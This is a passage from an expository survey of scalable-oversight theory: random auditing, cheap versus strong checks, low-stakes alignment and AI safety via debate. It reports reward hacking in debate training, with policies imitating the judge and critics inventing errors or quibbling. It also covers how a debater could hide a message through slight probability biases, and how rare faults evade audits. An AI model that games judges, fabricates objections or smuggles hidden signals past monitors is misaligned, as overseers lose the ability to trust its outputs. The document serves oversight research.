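*Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) analyses a version in which the learner can look at any number of options in each round, including ones it didn't choose, and pays d for each look. Leaving out constant factors, the regret including payments is at most

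(d n ln n)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + √(T ln n)

The √(T ln n) term remains even when looking is free. The other term is the label formula with the label cost set to nd, the price of looking at all n options. In the example with 100 options, paying for each option separately raises the limit on the total cost from about 39,600 to about 184,000. The learner buys a full set of observations in only about 610 rounds. The paper proves that no algorithm can improve on these rates in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

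Tsuchiya and Ito (2024), in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning*, keep the same worst-case rate but do better when the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The regret then grows only with the logarithm of T, in proportion to

max(d, 1) × n ln n × ln T / Δ²

where Δ is the difference in average loss between the best option and the next best. The improvement can take a very long run to appear. With 100 options, a price of 1 and a Δ of 0.1, this expression is about 640,000 for a million rounds, compared with about 79,000 from the worst-case formula. For a billion rounds it is about 950,000, compared with 7.8 million. (Both comparisons ignore constant factors.)

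An expert can also help before the decision. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024) study a learner that can query an expert in k of the rounds to find out which option is best in that round, and then choose it. Their motivating example is a platform that automatically decides whether to flag posts as harmful and can send a limited number to human reviewers.

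If the learner also sees all the losses after every round, k queries reduce the limit on regret from √(T ln n) to T ln n / k, once k is large enough to make the second expression smaller. With a million rounds and 100 options, 10,000 queries reduce the limit from about 2,100 to 460. The gain comes from rounds in which the best choice differs from the option that is best overall. If there are many such rounds, queries let the learner beat the fixed option it is compared with. If there are few, one option is nearly always best, and the learner finds it quickly even without queries.

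Free feedback after every round is unrealistic where checks are expensive. Russo and colleagues also consider a learner that sees losses only in rounds when it makes a query. Its regret is at most twice the smaller of T√(2 ln n / k) and T² ln n / k². For 100,000 queries in a million rounds, this bound is about 920, compared with 9,600 for the same number of ordinary labels. But if each query adds a fixed penalty to the regret, the total under the best choice of k still grows as T^(2/3), as it does for ordinary labels.

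### Deciding whether to look

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies the same kind of problem as Schulze and Evans, in which the agent decides at each step whether to accept a penalty to see its reward.

When the agent repeatedly chooses between a few options, its worst-case regret again grows as T^(2/3), whereas an ordinary bandit learner, which sees its rewards for free, can keep it to about √T. Suppose two options differ in average reward by 0.01. Telling them apart takes roughly 1/0.01², or 10,000, observations. An ordinary learner loses only 0.01 each time it tries the worse option, so it loses at most about 100 while finding out which is better. If the agent must give up 1 unit of reward for each observation, it loses about 10,000. It could lose just as much over a million rounds if it never found out and always chose the worse option.

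If the options' average rewards don't change, the best plan is to check the true reward for a while and then stop for good, because later checks leave fewer rounds in which to use what they reveal. This plan would be dangerous in training, where the policy can discover a new trick after the checks have stopped. The label-efficient algorithm requests labels at random throughout because its guarantee has to cover losses that change.

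An agent should observe the true reward whenever the information is worth more than its price, but that value is hard to calculate. One observation rarely changes which option seems best. Suppose one option has succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and another in 50 of 100. Another success raises the weaker option only from 50% to 50.5%, so an agent that values observations one at a time gives this one no value and stops too early. The agent has to consider whole series of observations, in which each result affects whether the next observation is worth its price.

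An exact calculation is possible for rewards of 0 or 1, but with T rounds and n options, the number of situations to consider grows in proportion to T^(2n). For 1,000 rounds, that is about 10^12 with two options and 10^60 with ten. The agent can't simplify the problem by scoring each option separately, because the choice between two options can depend on what it knows about a third. Standard methods that explore by making optimistic assumptions about uncertain options don't help the agent decide whether to pay to see a reward, because paying always earns less at that step than taking the same action without paying.

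Krueger and colleagues therefore propose a rule of thumb. The agent estimates how many observations in a row it would take to change which option it rates best, then compares their total price with the regret it expects if it commits now. If nine observations might be enough and each costs 2, the agent looks only if committing now would lose more than 18 on average. A tuning factor can make the agent look more readily. In simulations with 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it performed well more consistently across high and moderate prices.

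In tasks with several steps, some rewards are not worth seeing, however small the penalty for seeing them. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so knowing the reward for reaching it can't improve any move. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a corridor that forks near its end, where only the last two positions depend on the agent's choices. Methods that estimated the value of each reward separately did better there than methods that checked the reward at every position equally often, but did worse in a plain chain of positions because they checked too often. The agent can also learn how its actions change its position without any penalty, and sometimes it should do this before checking any reward.

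### Rewards that nobody can ever see

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* allows for cases where the reward stays hidden whatever the agent does. A Markov decision process is a task in which the next situation depends only on the current one and the agent's action. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees its reward. The agent can influence the monitor, for example by pressing a button that switches on a sensor.

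If some reward is never visible, the agent can't learn which task is real, because many tasks fit everything it could observe. The agent then aims for the minimax-optimal policy, the best policy assuming that every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value. Suppose one door leads to gold worth 0.1, another leads to a snake worth −10, and the agent can never see what lies behind a third. The minimax-optimal choice is the gold, even if the third door hides a treasure worth 1.

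An agent that assumed from the start that unseen rewards had the lowest value would never look for rewards that are hard, but not impossible, to see. The algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In some, the agent looks for rewards it hasn't yet seen, giving each one less priority after every failed attempt. In the others, it tries to do the task well, using optimistic estimates for rewards it has seen only a few times and assuming the lowest value for those it has never seen.

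The paper proves that, with high probability, the policy is within ε of minimax-optimal in all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out logarithmic factors, that number is proportional to

S × A × H / [ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ]

Here S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, H the maximum length of an episode, and γ the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, and halving it doubles the limit. When γ is 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ is ten billion. The result proves that such learning is possible in principle, but the limit is not a realistic estimate of how long it takes.

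In experiments on small tasks with hand-tuned settings, the algorithm beat the best earlier method in 43 of 48 tests and matched it in the rest. It found the minimax-optimal route through a small grid even when the monitor worked only while switched on, at a penalty of 0.2 per step, and revealed rewards only 5% of the time.

The minimax policy assumes the worst about hidden rewards, much like the confirm rule. But the confirm rule gives no reward to any unaudited output, while the minimax policy is permanently pessimistic only about rewards that no audit could ever reveal. Both give up good behaviour that nobody can confirm. The guarantee also assumes a truthful monitor, which shows either the real reward or nothing. A check that accepts an incorrect output breaks this assumption because it shows the wrong reward.

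### Accepting a cheap check or calling the strong one

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) is about using a finished model rather than training one. A weak check gives each response a score W between 0 and 1. The system can then accept the response, reject it, or call a strong check and follow its verdict.

If the score W is calibrated, 80% of responses with a score of 0.8 are right. The best plan is then to reject responses below a lower threshold, accept those above an upper threshold and send the rest to the strong check. Suppose that using the strong check counts as a loss of 1, and that accepting a wrong response or rejecting a right one counts as a loss of 4. Accepting a response then has an expected loss of 4(1 − W), and rejecting it has an expected loss of 4W. Both are greater than 1 when W is between 0.25 and 0.75, so the strong check is the best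 choice in that range.

A weak check is useful if it is calibrated and its scores are often close to 0 or 1, because the system can then skip the strong check for many responses. A check that gives every response a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated in this example, but the system would still have to send every response to the strong check.

Nobody knows in advance whether the scores are calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm that adjusts both thresholds as verdicts arrive. It sends a few responses to the strong check at random, even when their scores are clearly high or low. Without these random checks, the system could drift into accepting nearly everything and would never receive the verdicts that reveal the mistake. The algorithm uses inverse-propensity weighting, dividing each adjustment by the probability that the response was checked.

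The user sets a target α for the share of wrong responses that the system accepts and a target β for the share of right responses that it rejects. For any stream of questions and any weak check, both shares stay, with high probability, below their targets plus a margin that shrinks as responses accumulate. With a step size of 0.1 for the thresholds, a 10% chance of random checks and a confidence of 95%, the margin is still about 10 percentage points after 10,000 wrong responses and falls to about 1 point after a million.

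A low α doesn't mean most accepted responses are right. If 900 of 1,000 responses are wrong and the system accepts 5% of those, it accepts 45 wrong responses. Even if it also accepts all 100 right responses, 31% of what it accepts is wrong. The guarantee is also an average over all responses, so errors could be concentrated in one subject.

The reduction in strong checks depended on the task. On small Sudoku puzzles, where the system checked each digit in turn, calling the strong check every time solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. With both targets at 1%, the algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle. On the hardest mathematics problems tested, the weak check's scores were less decisive. Calling the strong check every time gave 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 strong checks per problem, while the algorithm reached 60% with 2.

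The proof does not depend on where the responses come from, so a similar limit on accepted errors might hold while a policy is still in training. That limit would not show what the policy learns. If the few accepted errors all use the same trick, training still reinforces it.

### What carries over to language models

The regret guarantees assume a finite list of options. The number of labels grows slowly with the number of options because it depends on the logarithm of that number. With 10^100 options instead of 100, the optimal number of labels in a million rounds rises only from about 13,200 to about 48,600. But the algorithm has to keep a weight for every option and compute every option's loss whenever it gets a label. This is practical for choosing among 100 saved versions of a model, but impossible when the options are all the policies a large network could represent.

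GRPO instead adjusts a single policy in small steps, using the few outputs it samples, and the guarantees don't cover that process. When an audit scores only one output, the formula for paid observations applies, and its limit grows with the cube root of n itself. For 10^100 options, that limit is far larger than the worst possible loss, so it gives no useful guarantee.

The losses must also have a known upper limit. If the largest possible loss is 1,000 instead of 1 and each label still adds 1 to the total loss, the formula gives about 1.32 million labels for a million rounds, so the learner should check everything.

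These guarantees also assume that the labels are right. If some are wrong, the guarantee limits regret as measured by the labels, which may differ from the true regret. If each option's labelled loss is wrong in up to 1% of a million rounds, the true regret can exceed the limit by up to 20,000, and collecting more labels doesn't reduce this excess. Guarantees for debate, in which two models argue before a judge, address the separate problem of getting a reliable verdict from limited human effort.

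Comparing the learner with the best fixed option can also set too low a standard. If all the saved versions share the same undetected fault, a learner with that fault has no regret. The theory is therefore most useful for limited decisions within a training project, such as choosing between reward models or saved versions, when one label scores every candidate. For training itself, the theory supports random auditing and reweighting as sound estimation methods, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting updates lead to a good policy.

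### Low stakes and irreversible errors

A limit on total loss is reassuring only if the total is what matters. Paul Christiano used this condition to define a simpler, low-stakes version of the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Stakes are low when no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

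In such a setting, developers can keep sampling a system's decisions at random, judge them carefully and train on the results. If the system handles a new kind of situation badly, the sample eventually includes some of the failures, and training corrects them. By assumption, the failures before then do little harm. Christiano argues that judging the sampled decisions well would then be enough, without proving that each decision is safe. The label-efficient algorithm is a small mathematical version of this argument, with regret measuring the harm from failures before the correction.

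The formula counts every error as a loss of at most 1, so an error that can't be undone can count the same as a wrong answer to a quiz question. In the example with a million rounds and 13,200 labels, suppose that one decision in 100,000 deletes a company's records. There is an 88% chance that none of the ten such decisions is labeled, and any label would arrive after the records had been deleted.

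The Sudoku experiment is a mild example of errors that don't average out, because one wrong digit often makes the rest of the puzzle unsolvable. If each of six steps has a 2% chance of letting through a fatal error, 11% of puzzles fail. When Kiyani and colleagues raised both error targets from 1% to 30%, the share of puzzles solved fell from 43.1% to 34.5%, close to the 33.6% they got with no strong checks.

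Christiano's condition excludes such cases by definition. It also excludes systems that could quickly interfere with their own training or take resources out of human control, since retraining would come too late. The argument reduces one part of the problem to judging samples well and leaves the rest to other methods.

The stakes are usually lower in training than in deployment. Nobody has to act on a policy's outputs during training, so a wrong one can simply lower the score, provided the system can't affect anything outside the training environment. But a fault too rare for the audits to find during training is still there when people start to rely on the model.

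Developers can audit reversible decisions at random and run a strong check before each irreversible one. This keeps the total amount of checking low if irreversible decisions are rare and easy to recognise. Deleting a database is easy to recognise, but a small change to a program that opens a security hole is not. If a less thorough check has to sort decisions by their stakes, it can make the same kinds of error as one that judges whether they are right.

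## Using a second model to find the claim worth checking

A random check is unlikely to land on the one faulty step in a long argument. In debate, one model, the defender, argues for its answer, and a second model, the critic, earns reward for exposing a flaw. A judge examines only the point in dispute and decides which model wins, which determines both rewards. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models this way on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Once trained, the defender can answer without a debate.

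### One faulty step in a million

Suppose an answer depends on a simulation with 1,048,576 elementary steps. Both models agree on the starting state. The defender states the final state and the state halfway through. If the final state is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and the critic chooses the half it disputes. The defender then states the midpoint of that half, the critic chooses again, and so on.

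The claims form a binary tree, in which each claim about a stretch of steps splits into two claims, one about each half. The debate follows a single path down the tree. Starting from 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps, one step is left after 20 rounds, and the judge checks only that step.

If a single step is faulty, it would take 524,288 random checks to have a 50% chance of finding it. The debate needs one check, but only if the critic picks the half containing the faulty step every time. A critic that picks correctly 95% of the time reaches the faulty step in 36% of debates. A critic that guesses reaches it in one of every 1,048,576 debates, which is no better than a single random check.

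### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They prove that, in a debate with a polynomial number of statements, this judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting the prime numbers with up to n binary digits. There are far too many numbers for the judge to test, but the debaters can keep halving the range they disagree about until the judge has to test only one number.

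The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues therefore treat it as an analogy. They say that debate with real models and people depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can show. In their small experiment, a classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

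### Flaws that neither side can find

A critic with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this obfuscated-arguments problem with the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors.

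A dishonest defender can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges and say of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of the claims about the ranges is false, but neither model can tell which, so the critic has to guess. The defender wins nearly every debate even though both models know its answer is wrong. In this case the judge could run the fast primality test, but other questions have no such test.

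The example violates the 2018 theorem's assumption of unlimited computing power, since a critic with unlimited power would find a factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments also arose in earlier debate experiments without anyone designing them.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making the defender write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater then needs only polynomial computation, even against an opponent with exponentially more.

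People don't always agree about a step, so the defender states the probability that a human judgement would come out positive. If the critic disputes that probability, the judge collects repeated human judgements of that one step and compares their average with the stated figure. The number needed depends on K, which measures how errors add up. If the probability at every step is off by at most ε, the probability of the final answer is off by at most about Kε. The protocol uses

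192 × (150K)² × ln 100

judgements, or about 20 million when K is 1. The number is "small" only in the sense that it stays the same as the argument gets longer, provided K does too. In the worst case K grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the saving disappears.

The defender also has more work to do. To justify a large change to a program, it would have to document how and why every part works, instead of explaining only the parts the critic disputes.

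### Estimating instead of locating

Prover-estimator debate keeps the step-by-step narrowing but changes the critic's job. The defender breaks its claim into subclaims, and the critic estimates how likely each is to be true. The defender then picks a subclaim and says whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low. If the defender is right about the direction, it receives a reward proportional to the size of the critic's error.

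Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify which. The critic gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the defender challenges one of these estimates as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, for an average of zero. The critic can also report that exactly one of the ten is false, so it can reject the whole argument without locating the flaw.

A critic with this power could also reject correct arguments by expressing doubt about many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest defender's argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρε, where a smaller ρ means a more robust argument. For an argument with d levels, they prove two results:

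- An honest defender that can answer all of its subclaims, and whose argument is stable, earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the critic does.
- For any defender, some critic can limit the defender's average payoff to its share of correct answers divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small amount η.

These results are from a July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the original main theorem. In the equilibrium studied, the defender chooses a strategy first and the critic responds to it. The defender then answers nearly all questions correctly if nearly all of them have stable arguments with answerable subclaims. A trainer can also tell whether training succeeded from the defender's average payoff, which falls below a known threshold if no such arguments are available.

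With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest defender is guaranteed a payoff of only 1/256. The critic's compute grows in proportion to 1/η², and η must be smaller than that payoff to be useful. The compute also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, so each claim must split into only a few.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Suppose a defender says that a majority of 99 published papers support a claim, and lists 66 that do. If the claim lacks a majority, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrongly listed, so a critic who checks one at random has at least a 26% chance of finding an error. If the defender lists only 50, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and a random check might have only a 2% chance of finding it. The protocol therefore lets the critic win at once by showing that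 the argument is too sensitive to small errors.

With ρ = 4, the critic has at least a one in four chance of choosing a false subclaim at each level. After three levels, the judge has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer. Running the debate 191 times, with one judgement per debate, raises this to at least 95%. If every claim rests on 99 others, checking every claim at the bottom level would take 970,299 judgements.

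The guarantee is also stronger than prover-estimator debate's. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and the result holds for every question, not only on average.

Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can find the flaw with substantially fewer than ρ^d judgements if its only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for it. In the million-step example, every step must be right, so ρ is 2 and ρ^d is 2²⁰, the number of steps. If the critic doesn't know where the flaw is, debate needs almost as many judgements as checking every step.

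### Correct verdicts with slanted evidence

A debater can also mislead a judge about something other than the question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe but selects evidence hinting that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict but also picks up a claim about the cause that nobody examined.

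The analysis uses the 2023 protocol, in which the defender states a probability at every step. To convey a hidden fact, the defender adds a small amount Δ to each probability if the fact is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is 150 times K, the shift is too small for an honest critic to challenge successfully, and the defender wins about as often as before. But the information revealed over T steps grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the judge's record reveals most of the hidden fact. With K = 1, the limit on Δ is about 1/2,400, so revealing most of the fact would take millions of steps.

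Holland and colleagues address this by also letting the critic challenge a persistent drift. The judge then compares the stated probabilities with human judgements over the last W steps. Averaging largely cancels random errors but not a constant bias, so the judge can detect a bias of 1/(d√W) or more. For W = 10,000 and K = 1, that is 1/15,000, less than a sixth of the shift that previously went undetected. A defender with such a bias wins at most 1 debate in 150, while an honest defender with the right answer still wins at least 60% of debates.

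The judge has to examine a whole window of steps instead of one, so debate saves the judge less work than it was meant to. The guarantee also covers only a constant bias. A defender that alternated between raising and lowering its probabilities in a known pattern could keep the average bias near zero and still send a message. Holland and colleagues ran no experiments with language models, so it is unclear whether training would produce such signals.

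### From equilibrium to training

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Proving that honest debate is an equilibrium doesn't show that training will find it. Irving and colleagues said only that they hoped it would. As with other reward-based training, a critic can learn a refutation only if it sometimes produces one.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that don't know in advance how the judge decides. In one example, the same question comes up T times, and each time the defender gives one of two answers and one of two arguments. One argument leads the judge to the right answer whatever the critic replies. With the other, the judge accepts whichever answer the critic supports.

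Suppose the critic always supports the defender. If the defender starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument, it wins every round and has no reason to change. This happens a quarter of the time, so the expected number of wrong answers is at least T/4, even though the defender loses at most 1.5 rounds on average.

The agreeable critic is optimal if its goal is to minimise worst-case losses, because a perfect defender would beat any critic every time. Lechner and colleagues instead judge the critic only on rounds it could have won. The best critic then always disagrees, and the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5. Ordinary training may avoid this problem because it rewards a critic for beating its actual opponent, which disagreeing would do here.

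In another example, debaters with this better goal still give wrong answers in half of the rounds in the worst case, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. However, cooperation is difficult to train because the trainer can reward a debater for persuading the judge, but can't reward both for finding the right answer without already knowing it.

Mistakes by the judge can also multiply. Suppose cooperating debaters would make at most 10 mistakes while learning from a perfect judge. If the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts, some problems force the debaters to make on the order of 1,000 mistakes, because the worst-case total is proportional to the product of those two numbers. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels themselves, many wrong labels cause close to one mistake each. Both results concern worst cases, so they don't predict how often real judges'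 mistakes will multiply.

### When a critic helps the judge

Debate has had mixed results in experiments. In early studies with human debaters and judges, one or two rounds of debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained language models to debate questions about short stories. The judge, also a model, could see only the passages that the debaters quoted. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, debate was the only method tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate. But when the judge can't see the story, some of the benefit may come from the quotations rather than the argument.

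In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see the whole problem and the proposed answer. They did not train any models. In each test, a stronger model answered the question and defended its answer, with or without a critic, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers.

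| Task | Defender and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Visual logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Visual logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small differences could be due to chance. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points.

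In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's view instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a trainer could test for both conditions before using debate.

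The successful critics helped mainly by reducing the rate at which judges approved wrong answers, by 7.3 to 10.0 points. In training, those wrong answers would have been accepted. Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier work in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist. Such critiques could be most useful to raters who, like the readers given three minutes for a long passage, can't check everything.

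### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate as a training method at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge provides the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed judge. In the debate runs, the trained model learned to act as both defender and critic. The judge voted eight times on each answer. The defender's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

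| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the true answer | 77.3% |

The more important difference appeared later in training. With the judge alone, accuracy fell from its peak while the reward kept rising. The policy learned to add comments that imitated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its outputs contained them. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters when nobody has the true answers, because the trainer can't tell when to stop.

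The critic can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic learned to quibble about a problem's wording. It also rarely admitted that a solution was right, although one version of its instructions told it to.

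When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and shortening its responses, the critic often invented quotations and errors. Letting the defender reply made the weakened judge more reliable and the policy more accurate, but it did not help with the standard judge.

Kenton and colleagues also trained critics using the true answers. A critic that only had to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do it accurately, but one that had to convince the judge of the truth improved slowly. Finding the error may therefore be easier than getting a weak judge to recognise it. Debates did no better than the judge alone when the critic didn't train alongside the defender, or when the rules allowed draws.

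A similar experiment by another group went less well. According to Kenton and colleagues, the policy's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. They point out that the other group's model could already solve most of its problems at the start, which may explain part of the difference. A third group imitated debate training by sampling many outputs and keeping the most successful. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

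None of these training experiments tested the saving in the million-step example. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. An answer can be right despite a faulty step, so the judge might still have had to solve the whole problem after the critic found a real error.
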